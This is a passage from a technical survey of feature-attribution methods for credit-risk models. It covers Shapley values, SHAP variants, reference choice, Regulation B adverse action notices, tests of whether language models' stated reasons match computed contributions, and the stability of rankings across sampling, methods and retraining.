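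That total is correct because the model's only interaction involves two features. If the 1.6 appeared only when three features occurred together, the Shapley value would give each of them 0.53. The equal-weight surrogate would give each 0.40 and leave 0.40 of the difference unassigned.

### KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP and integrated gradients

Lundberg and Lee's SHAP is a family of methods for computing or estimating Shapley values. KernelSHAP, the version for models of any type, fits a linear surrogate as LIME does but weights the combinations differently. It requires the surrogate to match the model exactly at the case and at the reference. Among the other combinations, it gives the most weight to those with very few or nearly all features switched. With four features, a combination with one or three switched gets twice the weight of a combination with two. If the regression includes every combination,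 its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, however many features interact. In practice, KernelSHAP uses a sample of the combinations, so the coefficients are estimates.

Permutation sampling is a more direct method that draws a few random orders, switches the features one at a time in each order and averages the changes. In a single order, the whole 1.6 in the loan example goes to history or utilization, whichever comes later. Reversing the order gives the 1.6 to the other feature, so averaging the two passes gives all four contributions exactly. Models with more complicated interactions need more orders, and the estimates vary from run to run.

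*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) compares how many model runs two methods need to explain one case from a loan model with 21 features, using five reference records. KernelSHAP needs about 5 × 21² = 2,205 runs, and permutation sampling with four orders needs about 4 × 22 × 5 = 440. These figures are rough because KernelSHAP's sample size is adjustable and permutation sampling may run each order in both directions, as the paper's budget rule implies, which would raise the 440 to about 840. Both methods need far fewer runs than an exact calculation, which would require two million combinations for each reference record.

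Tree models allow an exact shortcut. Gradient-boosted models and random forests combine the outputs of many decision trees, and Shapley's condition about sums lets an analyst handle the trees one by one. The loan model could be the sum of three small trees, one splitting on delinquency, one on inquiries, and one on history and then utilization. The third tree alone would produce the two contributions of 0.8. TreeSHAP, from 2018, computes the contributions for each tree by following its branches and tracking what share of the feature combinations reaches each leaf, so it doesn't have to list the combinations. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the trees' depth. Doubling the number of features squares the work in the exact calculation, but doesn't in itself do so in TreeSHAP. TreeSHAP is exact only for its own definition of a missing feature.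 The original version fills in a missing feature from the training records that passed through each branch, so its results may differ from those of a calculation that uses one chosen reference.

Neural networks allow a different shortcut, because a program can compute the slope of the score with respect to every feature at once. The slope at the applicant's own record would give history and utilization 1.6 each, like the narrowest LIME surrogate. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, instead follows a straight line from the reference to the case, averages each feature's slope along it and multiplies that average by the feature's total change. Halfway along the line in the loan example, h and u are both 0.5, and the slope for history is 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. This is also the average over the whole line, so the method again gives 0.8, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.0. However, the halfway point represents an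 applicant with half a delinquency, and a network may produce odd scores for records that can't exist.

The method fails for tree models. As Nair and colleagues point out in another context, a tree's score is piecewise constant. It stays flat and then jumps at a split, for example where utilization passes 80 percent. The slope is zero on the flat parts and undefined at the jump, so averaging the slopes would give every feature a contribution of zero, even if the score had risen by 3.8.

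### When a language model does the scoring

Some researchers have tested large language models as credit scorers by listing an applicant's details in a prompt and asking for a probability. A reviewer can then ask the model which features mattered. The answer is another output of the model, so she needs to compare it with contributions computed from the scores, even if it is fluent and sensible.

Permutation sampling works on any model, including language models. AlMarri and Marti's group used it to explain how three small open language models scored 250 loans, and compared the results with those for LightGBM, a boosted-tree model. The data came from the online lender LendingClub, which gives each loan a grade and a finer sub-grade. Averaged over the cases, sub-grade had the most influence on LightGBM's predictions. The broader grade had the most influence for all three language models, but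 ranked last among the ten features the paper lists for LightGBM. LightGBM also predicted better, reaching 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the language models reached between 0.61 and 0.67.

*TabSHAP* (Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi, 2026) leaves features out of the prompt. It removes whole fields, such as "age:50", because deleting only part of one could leave the model with a false age. For each case, it tries up to 800 combinations of fields and measures how closely the model's probabilities match those for the full record. A field's contribution is the average match when the field is present minus the average match when it is absent.

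This measure resembles the equal-weight surrogate more than the Shapley value, and Chaudhary and colleagues call it a proxy. It also loses information a lender would need, because it records how far the probabilities moved but not in which direction. A clean payment record and a string of defaults could therefore get the same contribution. The final step rescales the contributions so that they add up to one and the weakest field gets zero, so they no longer add up to a difference in scores. The order still reflects the model's behavior to some extent. On census and heart disease data, deleting the top-ranked fields reduced the model's confidence faster than deleting fields at random.

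In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' stated reasons match computed ones. They asked four open models whether each feature had a positive, negative or neutral impact in three financial tasks, then compared the answers with the direction in which the feature's SHAP values moved as its value rose. Averaged over the tasks, the two agreed for 25 to 57 percent of features, depending on the model and the prompt. Guessing among the three answers would give 33 percent. On the loan data, when the prompt also requested an explanation, the best model matched SHAP on eight of the twelve features and the worst on three. They suspect that the models judged features by their names, and suggest replacing the names with neutral labels to test this.

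The test has weaknesses. The prompt named a feature but described no applicant, so the answers were about the feature in general and did not explain a particular decision. The prompt also used the phrase "on the classification task" to describe the feature's impact, so "positive" could mean that the feature is useful for the task. The models were small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

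Li, Xu and Li (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*, tested nine models, including commercial ones, on 15 tasks, among them three standard credit datasets. After a model had made its predictions, they asked it to rank all the features by influence. They then removed each feature from all records and measured how much accuracy fell. The stated and measured rankings often disagreed, even for models that predicted well. But a fall in accuracy is an imperfect measure of influence. If grade and sub-grade carry much the same information, removing either one may hardly affect accuracy, though both may affect the score. The rankings also describe the model's behavior over a whole dataset, so they can't show whether its stated reasons for one applicant are right.

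A lender might instead ask a language model to explain scores from a conventional model. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, using three commercial language models and 500 LendingClub loans with 24 features. They gave each language model the borrower's details and the predicted probability of default, and asked for the four most important features. The table shows the average share of these that were also in the computed top four. Random picks would match 4/24, or 17 percent, on average.

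| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | Boosted trees, no examples | Boosted trees, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 52% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% | 10% | 20% |

Without examples, half of the results are worse than random picks. Part of the gap for logistic regression may come from how Geng and colleagues computed the ranking. They multiplied each feature's coefficient by its value, without subtracting a reference value. Unless they had centered the features beforehand, this compares every borrower with one whose features are all zero, and no human analyst would rank features that way. The boosted-tree rankings came from SHAP and don't have this problem, but the best result for them is only 38 percent.

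When the prompt contained the computed ranking, the language models copied it correctly in 2,999 of 3,000 attempts. The one error changed "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months", which might lead an applicant to conclude that the credit bureau had mixed up her file. A language model can therefore turn computed contributions into readable text, provided somebody checks the wording.

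The most favorable evidence for stated reasons comes from Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI flagship model at the time, to choose between two options, such as apartments or loans, as each of 100 invented people would. Each person gave five attributes random weights, which the training examples never mentioned. The researchers estimated the weights the model used from its later choices, and separately asked it to report them. The reported and estimated weights had a correlation of 0.54. For a copy of the model without this training, asked the same questions, the correlation was only 0.10, so general knowledge of what people like can't explain the result. After further training on correct reports for half of the people, the correlation for the other half rose to 0.74.

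This shows that a language model's description of its own choices can be informative. But a correlation of 0.74 means that the reports explain only about 55 percent of the variation in the weights, too little to reliably order two features of similar importance. The weights also differ from contributions to a single decision. An attribute with a large weight contributes nothing if both options have the same value for it, just as an overdue account contributes nothing when the reference has one too. For now, a lender that scores applicants with a language model should compute the contributions and check the model's stated reasons against them.

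### Matching the method to the model

The choice of method depends mainly on the type of model and on what the reviewer can do with it.

| Model | What the reviewer needs | Suitable method | Approximate work per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, such as a points card | the points or coefficients | coefficient times difference | one subtraction per feature |
| Any type, up to about 20 features | scores for altered records | exact Shapley value | 2^M scores |
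| Any type, more features | scores for altered records | KernelSHAP or permutation sampling | hundreds to thousands of scores |
| Tree ensemble | the trees themselves | TreeSHAP | one pass through the trees |
| Neural network | slopes from inside the model | integrated gradients | dozens to hundreds of slope calculations |
| Language model | probabilities for altered prompts | permutation sampling, whole fields at a time | about 400 to 800 prompts |

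LIME works with any model that returns scores for altered records. It suits a developer who wants to know how a model behaves close to one case, or someone explaining a text with hundreds of words, where a short list of words is more useful than a complete division of the score. It suits a declined loan less well, because the lender has to account for the whole difference from an approved applicant. Anyone who uses it for loans should report the width and show whether the ranking changes at half and twice that width. In the loan example, widths of 0.5, 1 and 2 would produce all three orders.

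A bank's own validation team can usually open the model file, so it can use TreeSHAP on boosted trees and get the same answer each time. An outside auditor may only be able to submit records and receive scores. For 60 cases with 21 features, permutation sampling at 440 submissions per case would take 26,400 submissions, and KernelSHAP at 2,205 per case would take 132,300. If the model is a set of trees, a lender's computer could handle either in minutes. If it is a language model that takes a second per prompt, permutation sampling would take a little over seven hours and KernelSHAP about a day and a half.

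## Choosing what to compare the applicant with

A contribution measures a difference between the case and a reference, so it can change when the reference does. The calculations so far compared the declined applicant with someone who has none of the four problems and scores −4.0. Suppose the lender instead compares her with an approved applicant who also has a short history and recent inquiries, but has low utilization and no delinquency. That applicant scores −3.0, so the contributions must now add up to 2.8 instead of 3.8. History and inquiries contribute nothing, because the two applicants match on both. Delinquency still contributes 1.2. Utilization contributes the full 1.6, because both applicants have short histories, and high utilization then adds 1.6 regardless of the order in which the analyst switches the features. Utilization moves from last place, tied with history, to first,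 although the applicant and the model have not changed.

An analyst can also compare the applicant with several references and average the results. Weighting these two references equally gives utilization and delinquency 1.2 each, so the two features tie for first place. Giving more weight to the reference applicant with no problems would put delinquency ahead.

| Features the reference applicant has | Reference score | History | Utilization | Delinquency | Inquiries | Sum |
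|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none of the four | −4.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| short history, inquiries | −3.0 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 2.8 |
| average of the two rows above | −3.5 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| short history, high utilization | −2.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| delinquency, inquiries | −1.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| short history, delinquency, inquiries | −1.8 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |

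Each row adds up to the applicant's score minus the reference score, so the arithmetic can't show which row to use.

Averaging also requires a choice of scale. In an example from Sudjianto and Burakov, scores of 0 and 4, measured in log-odds, are equally likely. Their average is 2, which corresponds to a risk of 88 percent. But the two scores correspond to risks of 50 and 98 percent, which average 74 percent, equivalent to a score of only 1.05. An applicant's distance from "the average borrower" therefore depends on whether the analyst averages scores or risks.

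### Ideal profiles, percentiles and the nearest approval

Nair and colleagues discuss several references, and their method works with any of them. They report that lenders commonly use a profile with the best or nearly the best value of every feature. In *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, McBurnett, Turner and colleagues describe an industry-standard version called "points below maximum", which ranks features by how many points the consumer loses on each compared with the best possible value. In the loan example, the ideal profile is the applicant with none of the four problems.

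An ideal profile is easy to explain and is the same for everyone, but comparing an applicant with it can rank a feature highly even when the applicant is similar to most approved borrowers on that feature. Suppose a model gives the most points for an account opened 25 years ago, and the typical approved borrower's oldest account is eight years old. A declined applicant whose oldest account is also eight years old still loses many points compared with the ideal.

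McBurnett and Turner's group, who work for the credit bureau Equifax and promote its model in their paper, object to any explanation that uses other consumers' data. That would rule out comparing an applicant with approved borrowers. The objection is hard to reconcile with American regulation, because both example comparisons in the official guidance use averages of other applicants.

Nair and colleagues suggest that a percentile of each feature, such as the median, is arguably more reasonable than the maximum. They used the 75th percentile in the case study described earlier. The first declined applicant's log-odds were −0.88, compared with −4.12 for the reference profile and −1.10 at the lender's 25 percent threshold. The method divided the 3.24 difference between her and the reference profile among the features, but she missed the threshold by only 0.22. The ranking therefore mostly explains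 the difference in log-odds between an excellent borrower and a barely acceptable one.

The percentile profile also affected what the ranking could show about utilization. In the profile, 52 percent of accounts had more than half of their credit in use, compared with 53 percent for the applicant, so that feature contributed only 0.001. A profile built from percentiles calculated separately for each feature may also not match any real borrower.

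Nair and colleagues consider the nearest point on the decision boundary the reference most favorable to the applicant, because it shows the smallest change that would have got her the loan. In the example, either low utilization or a longer history would bring the applicant's score to −1.8, so she needs only one of them. The lender can break such ties by considering only features that applicants can readily change. She can pay down her cards but can't make her history longer, so the reference becomes the last row of the table. Utilization then contributes 1.6 and everything else zero. This shows her what to do next, but it leaves out the delinquency, which raised her score by 1.2.

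Nair and colleagues also note that the boundary is estimated from data, so its position is uncertain, and that the reference differs from one applicant to the next, which makes it harder to explain to many customers. "Nearest" also depends on the units, because someone has to decide how many inquiries equal ten percentage points of utilization.

The jumps in a tree model's score create another problem. If a split falls at 80 percent utilization, an applicant at 80.1 percent might pass at 80, and that tenth of a percentage point would account for the whole 1.6. Nair and colleagues argue that a lender can't justify such a rule to applicants, though they note that the jumps may be small in a model that combines many trees.

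*Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026), a paper on boosted trees, compares the applicant with an existing accepted case instead of a calculated point, and accounts for the difference between their scores. It acknowledges that an optimizer can find a smaller change than any case on file would suggest. However, the lender can point to a combination of features that actually occurred and that the model accepted.

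### References near the threshold

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires no particular method for selecting the reasons in an adverse action notice. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the official interpretation gives two example methods. In one, the lender finds the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score. In the other, the lender uses the average of all applicants instead.

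The two comparisons can give very different results. In the earlier example, 20 percent of the lender's applicants had a past delinquency, so the declined applicant's delinquency contributes 0.80 × 1.2 = 0.96 in a comparison with all applicants. But the applicants who only just passed, at −1.8, all have a delinquency and recent inquiries, so neither feature contributes anything in a comparison with them.

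Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the threshold. A notice explains why the lender declined an application rather than approving it, so the comparison should reflect the standard for approval. The regulation's first example makes such a comparison. Notices are also meant to teach applicants where they fell short, and a comparison with a borrower approved by a wide margin does that poorly.

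This is a good case for excluding ideal profiles from notices, but "near the threshold" is still vague. In the loan example, a band reaching 0.3 below the threshold contains only applicants at −1.8. If they have neither a short history nor high utilization, those two features contribute 0.8 each and the others zero. A band reaching 0.8 below the threshold also includes the applicants at −2.4, who have a short history and high utilization but no delinquency or inquiries. If the two kinds of applicant are equally common, the average contributions are 0.6 for delinquency, 0.5 for inquiries and 0.4 each for history and utilization. The wider band reverses the ranking, and the regulation's phrase "slightly above", as Shanklin and colleagues report it, doesn't specify which band to use.

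Delinquency scores zero in the narrow band because this lender approves people with a delinquency and recent inquiries, so those problems don't distinguish the applicant from them. The omission isn't necessarily a mistake, but the zero doesn't mean that the model ignored her delinquency.

An auditor looking for discrimination may need a different reference. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) sets the features linked to a protected characteristic to the values of the advantaged group, the one with the higher rate of favorable decisions. Its reason for rejecting the population mean is that a decision using no protected information could still show an effect. That reason is weak when the analyst only puts new values into the model, because a model that ignores a feature returns the same score whatever the feature's value.

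A better reason to compare applicants with the advantaged group is that the auditor then sees the full difference in treatment. Suppose a feature adds 1.0 to the score of every applicant in the other group, which makes up half of the population. Compared with the mean, the feature contributes 0.5 for that group and −0.5 for the advantaged group. Compared with the advantaged group, it contributes 1.0 for that group and 0 for the advantaged group.

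### How often the reference changes the leading reason

Sudjianto and Burakov used simulated credit bureau data to measure the effect of the reference. They generated five datasets of 300,000 files each. Every file has six groups of features, which they call blocks: revolving credit, delinquency, file age, credit seeking (inquiries and new accounts), installment debt and public records. The blocks are correlated because three hidden factors, such as financial stress, influence them. The researchers also wrote the formula that sets each borrower's true risk of default, and included several interactions in it.

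In each dataset, they trained a gradient-boosted model on 100,000 files and set a threshold that declined the riskiest 20 percent of applicants. They then explained 400 declines, comparing each applicant with 50 approved ones whose scores were within 0.3 of the threshold. In one version they drew the 50 at random from this band, and in the other they chose the 50 most similar to the applicant, measured by how often the two files ended up in the same leaf of the model's trees. They computed exact Shapley values for the six blocks against each of the 50 and averaged them.

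Switching from random to similar references changed the leading block for 32 percent of the declined applicants. The median rank correlation between the two sets of contributions was 0.67, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The most common change was from delinquency to revolving credit, which occurred for 11 percent of applicants. Another 5 percent changed in the opposite direction.

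Errors in the model mattered much less. Sudjianto and Burakov knew the true risk formula, so they could explain it too, using the same references. The fitted model and the true formula had the same leading block for 93 percent of applicants. Replacing the model with one from either of two other software libraries, again with the same references, left the leading block unchanged for 94 to 97 percent.

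One applicant shows how the change happens. She had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53 percent of a $30,809 credit limit. The random references were also using 53 percent of their limits on average, but only 54 percent of them had any delinquency. When she was compared with them, delinquency contributed 1.87 to the difference in score and revolving credit contributed −0.07. The similar references all had a delinquency, but they were using 27 percent of their limits on average. When she was compared with this group, delinquency contributed 0.61 and revolving credit 1.14. The total difference in score was almost the same in both comparisons, 1.76 and 1.75. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because her change was unusually large, so most of the 32 percent had smaller changes.

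The 32 percent figure comes from artificial data with built-in interactions, and it could be higher or lower for a real portfolio. It also counts only changes in first place, and a notice that lists four of the six blocks might still include the same four in a different order. But both groups of references had barely passed, so even a lender that follows the advice to stay near the threshold can end up with either ranking. The lender should record how it selects references, and a reviewer should recompute a few cases with another reasonable selection. If the same feature ranks first both times, the reviewer can be more confident in naming it as the main reason.

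### What replaces a missing feature

When the reference is a population, the analyst also has to decide how to fill in the features not yet switched to the case's values. Independent replacement draws them from the whole population. Conditional replacement draws them only from records that match the case on the features already switched. The two methods give the same result if the features are unrelated, but credit features usually are related. For example, people with overdue accounts also tend to have nearly full cards.

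Suppose a model has two features, x1 and x2, and its output is x1. It doesn't use x2, but in the data x2 always equals x1. Both features have a mean of 0, and both equal 2 in the case being explained.

| Features set to the case's values | Average output, independent replacement | Average output, conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 2 | 2 |
| x2 only | 0 | 2 |
| both | 2 | 2 |

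The methods differ only when x2 alone is set to 2. Independent replacement draws x1 from all records, so the average output is 0. Conditional replacement draws x1 only from records where x2 is 2. In those records x1 is also 2, so the average output is 2. The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be set. With independent replacement, x1 adds 2 in both orders and x2 adds nothing, so the contributions are 2 and 0. With conditional replacement, whichever feature is set first adds 2 and the other adds nothing, so the contributions are 1 and 1.

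Supporters of independent replacement call it "true to the model" because x2, which the model doesn't use, gets no credit. A developer who wants to know which field to repair, or an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses postcode, needs this property.

This approach has the defect of running the model on impossible applicants, such as one with x1 at 0 and x2 at 2. In credit, an applicant might owe $9,000 on a limit of $10,000 while the reference owes $1,000 on the same limit. If the analyst gives the reference the applicant's balance but leaves the utilization field unchanged, the record shows a $9,000 balance, a $10,000 limit and 10 percent utilization instead of 90. No training record looked like that, and Nair and colleagues warn that a fitted model is unreliable outside the range of its data. The resulting contributions may partly reflect arbitrary scores for such records.

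Conditional replacement avoids such records, and its supporters call it "true to the data". They can also point out that independent replacement gives opposite rankings for a model that uses only x1 and a model that uses only x2, even though the two models give every real applicant the same score. Conditional replacement gives both models the same ranking, which describes the information the features carry.

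Conditional replacement can, however, give credit to features the model never uses. Sudjianto and Burakov removed the direct effect of installment debt from their default formula and repeated a conditional calculation for 200 declined applicants. The average credit for installment debt fell only from 0.129 to 0.116, because the amount outstanding was still informative about financial stress. An applicant given such a result might pay off a car loan and find that her score hadn't changed. The result would also be hard to defend in a notice, since the official interpretation, as quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, requires reasons to relate only to "factors actually scored". Independent replacement is therefore safer for explaining a lender's decision, while conditional replacement suits an analyst studying how features relate to risk in the data.

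Grouping related features removes much of the conflict. If the analyst treats x1 and x2 as a single feature, that feature contributes 2 under either method. Nair and colleagues recommend grouping highly correlated features. Their first declined applicant had three inquiries in the past 12 months, which contributed 1.01, and four credit card inquiries in the past 24 months, which contributed only 0.19. They suspected the low second figure might be an artifact of the correlation between the two counts. As a group, the inquiries contributed 1.17.

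For their second applicant, the age of the oldest account had ranked just behind two of the three measures of overdue debt. Together, those three measures contributed 4.48, or 76 percent of the whole difference, while the age of the oldest account contributed 1.79. Grouping them makes it much clearer that overdue debt was the main problem.

Switching features in groups also prevents the most obvious impossible records. Sudjianto and Burakov always switched balance, limit and utilization together, then checked the model on the mixed records that remained. Its typical error on those records was 0.24 to 0.27 in log-odds, about the same as the 0.23 to 0.30 for real declined applicants. This is reassuring, but it comes from one simulation in which only the three hidden factors linked the blocks. Real files may have other links between groups, which such a check would need to cover.

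Grouping features loses detail. The lender can't tell from a contribution of 1.14 for revolving credit whether the applicant's balance was too high or her limit too low, and it needs a further comparison within the group before it can name one of them as the reason.

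## Testing the ranking: does it repeat, and does it match the model?

A reviewer can test the ranking for the declined applicant by computing it again. She can draw new random samples, use another method or explain a retrained model, and a change in the order means something different in each case. But a ranking can repeat every time and still misdescribe the model, so she also has to test whether it is faithful.

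### New random samples

In the loan example a computer can score all 16 combinations of features, so the Shapley values have no sampling error. For larger models, KernelSHAP and permutation sampling score only some of the combinations. Each contribution is then an estimate with a standard error, which measures how much the estimate typically varies from run to run. Suppose a program estimates a contribution of 1.2 for delinquency and 1.0 for inquiries, each with an independent standard error of 0.15. The standard error of the difference is √(0.15² + 0.15²) = 0.212, so the difference of 0.2 is 0.2 / 0.212 = 0.94 standard errors above zero. A reviewer who wants 95 percent confidence that the contributions differ needs this ratio, called z, to be at least 1.96. If the exact difference is 0.2, about one run in six would rank inquiries first.

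Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of samples. To raise z from 0.94 to 1.96, the program needs (1.96 / 0.943)² ≈ 4.3 times as many samples, or about 1,900 model scores instead of 440. With that many, the reviewer still has only a 50 percent chance of separating the two features, because the new estimate is as likely to fall below 0.2 as above it. For an 80 percent chance, she needs about 8.8 times the original number. If the exact difference is zero, as it is for history and utilization in the loan example, no number of samples will separate the features.

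This calculation assumes that the reviewer chose the two features before she saw the results. Usually she looks at the ranking first and then asks whether the top feature belongs there. In a model with 20 features, the top feature may rank first partly by chance. The usual correction accounts for all 190 possible pairs, which makes the test so strict that few rankings pass it.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, use a test that accounts for how the top feature was selected. Given that the feature ranked first, the test calculates how likely so large a lead would be if some other feature's exact contribution were at least as large. When the runner-up is the hardest feature to rule out, the test compares only the top two features and requires a z of 1.96, however many other features there are.

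Two procedures use this test. The first certifies the order of the top features. It tests the top-ranked feature against all the others, then the second against every feature below it, and continues down the list until a test fails. If it stops after K features, those K are in the correct order with a probability of at least 95 percent. The second procedure certifies a set. The user fixes K in advance, and the procedure tests whether each of the top K features ranks above every feature outside the set, without ordering the features inside it. A lender that lists four reasons in no particular order needs only the second procedure.

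A program that keeps sampling until a test succeeds will certify too many rankings, because each additional check is another chance for the test to succeed by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two methods that avoid this. SPRT-SHAP uses a stricter test that remains valid however often the program checks the results. StableSHAP discards the samples for any two features it fails to separate, estimates how many it needs and draws that many new ones. It samples each feature separately, so it can draw most of its samples for close pairs near the top of the list. On one census record, the 100 initial samples were enough for the leading feature, marital status, which was far ahead of the rest.

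Goldwasser and Hooker tested the procedures on neural networks trained on five datasets, with 30 cases from each and 50 runs per case. Wherever the procedures certified a ranking, the error rate stayed within the chosen limit. The proofs assume that the estimates are independent. KernelSHAP's estimates aren't quite independent, because it uses the same samples for every feature, but its error rates also stayed within the limit.

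In more than a quarter of cases from German Credit, a standard set of 1,000 loans with 20 features, the order procedure could not certify even the top feature at an error limit of 5 percent. In the typical case it certified one feature, or two at a limit of 20 percent. A lender could improve these results by using more samples per run, which takes more computing, or could avoid sampling error by using an exact method such as TreeSHAP on boosted trees. But a certificate covers only sampling error, and it applies to one model, one method and one choice of reference.

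### Another method

Two methods can produce different rankings even when neither has sampling error. For the declined applicant, the narrowest LIME surrogate ranked history and utilization tied for first, followed by delinquency and then inquiries, while the Shapley values put delinquency and inquiries ahead of the tied pair. The rank correlation between the two full rankings is −0.78, close to a complete reversal. Two-reason lists drawn from these rankings would have no feature in common. The overlap depends on the length of the lists, and four-reason lists would overlap completely because the model has only four features.

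Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed data scientists about what counts as disagreement between explanations, built measures from their answers, and studied how often methods disagreed and what practitioners did about it. Of the interviewees, 84 percent said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. That figure is a share of people, so it doesn't show how often two methods would give the same applicant different reasons.

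*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making agreement between explanation methods part of the training objective, because the methods often conflict on neural networks trained only for accuracy. The developer can then decide how much disagreement to accept. Training this way changes the model as well as its explanations. LIME and the Shapley value agree at any width if the model has no interactions and they use the same reference, so training could increase agreement by weakening the interactions. A lender would have to check whether the new model predicts defaults as well as one trained only for accuracy.

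Agreement also doesn't prove that an explanation is right, because two methods can agree by relying on scores for the same impossible records. Methods can disagree without either being wrong if, like the narrow surrogate and the Shapley value, they measure different things. The reviewer then has to decide which one she wants to know.

Krishna and colleagues hoped that better evaluation metrics would help practitioners tell reliable explanations from unreliable ones. Later work found that the metrics also conflict with one another, as the deletion tests below illustrate.

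### A retrained model

Suppose a lender records late payments in two fields, "past delinquency" and "late-payment flag", which always have the same value. Training could produce a loan model that adds 1.2 for the first field, one that adds 1.2 for the second, or one that adds 0.6 for each. All three give every applicant the same score, but the feature rankings for the declined applicant differ.

| Version | Past delinquency | Late-payment flag | Inquiries | History | Utilization | Ranked first |
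|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | past delinquency |
| B | 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | late-payment flag |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | inquiries |

Many real features are strongly correlated, or collinear, though few are exact copies of one another. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking follows the order of the model's own contributions, a stable one is the same for every model that training might produce, and a complete one orders every pair of features without ties. The proof assumes that training can produce one model that relies more on feature j than on feature k, and another that relies more on k. A stable and complete ranking must place the same one of these two features higher for both models, so it can't be faithful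 to both.

How much the proof matters depends on how often its assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues argue that it always holds if the two features are interchangeable in the data and training involves chance but has no built-in preference for either. In boosted trees, an early tree has to split on one of the two. That feature then accounts for most of the information they share, which leaves less for the other to explain in later trees. Their formula for the resulting imbalance is 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, it predicts that the early feature will receive 5.3 times the importance of the other. In their simulations the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth, so the formula greatly overstates the imbalance, but the impossibility proof doesn't depend on the formula.

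Their tests on real data show that correlation alone doesn't make a ranking unstable. In a set of breast tumor measurements, two features with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance changed places in 48 percent of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, changed places in only 2 percent. In LendingClub data on 32,581 loans, three pairs of features had correlations of 0.5 or more, but none was unstable, and one feature in each pair was consistently more important.

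Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 models on each, and found unstable pairs in 68 percent of them. In their introduction, they describe this as the share of datasets in which the most important feature changes. But they counted a dataset if any pair of correlated features appeared in its less common order in more than 10 percent of the models, even if that pair was near the bottom of the ranking.

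For neural networks, retraining can change the ranking much more than sampling error does. On the tumor data, which has 435 pairs of features, Caraker and colleagues explained a single network 20 times with KernelSHAP, using a new random set of 50 reference records each time. Eleven percent of the pairs were unstable, compared with 87 percent when they explained 20 separately trained networks instead.

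Most of these results concern importance averaged over many cases, while an applicant receives the reasons for one case. Caraker and colleagues argue that rankings for single cases are, on average, at least as unstable as the averaged ranking. Their calculation doesn't establish this, because it compares how much the contributions vary but assumes that averaging leaves the gap between two features unchanged. Suppose salary matters much more than bonus for half of the applicants and much less for the other half. The two averages are nearly equal, so small differences between models can reverse their order, while the order for each applicant stays the same.

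Their lending simulation is more useful here because it looks at individual applicants. They generated 10,000 loan applications with eight features. Five were kinds of income (salary, bonus, overtime, commission and equity) with correlations of 0.7, and the other three were uncorrelated. They trained 25 boosted-tree models. The top reason varied between models for 43.2 percent of the 6,602 declined applicants, and the top two reasons varied for 71.8 percent. The most common change was between salary and bonus, which affected 10.8 percent of the declined applicants.

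If the 43.2 percent includes every applicant for whom at least one model disagreed with the rest, it exaggerates the effect of a single retraining. It would include an applicant for whom 24 models name salary and one names bonus, even though two of those models picked at random would disagree only 8 percent of the time. The simulation also makes instability likely, because most of the features measure nearly the same thing. A lender would probably describe both salary and bonus to the applicant as insufficient income, so a change from one to the other would leave her notice the same.

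#### A fault of the explanation or a fact about the models

In the example with two late-payment fields, all three rankings are correct. Version A uses the past delinquency field and ignores the flag, and version B does the opposite. The explanations differ because the models differ, and a method that gave the same answer for both would be wrong about at least one. Caraker and colleagues likewise say that SHAP correctly computes each model's Shapley values.

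Instability still limits what a reviewer can conclude. If the lender used version A, she can say that the past delinquency field raised this applicant's score by 1.2, but not that the field predicts default better than the late-payment flag or that next year's model will use it. An applicant who spends months correcting one field might find that a retrained model uses the other.

Fixing the random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, makes the ranking repeat but doesn't make the choice between the features less arbitrary. The same is true of removing all chance from the training. When Caraker and colleagues turned off the random selection of rows and columns in XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, all 50 models gave identical rankings. When they then trained each model on a different 80 percent of the data, the rankings varied again. A reviewer who wants to know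 whether a ranking depends on chance should ask for models trained on different samples of the data, not just a second run of the same program.

#### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy, DASH, which averages the absolute SHAP values from independently trained models, usually 25 or more, and reports a tie when the average can't separate two features. The lender keeps its original model and predictions and changes only the explanation.

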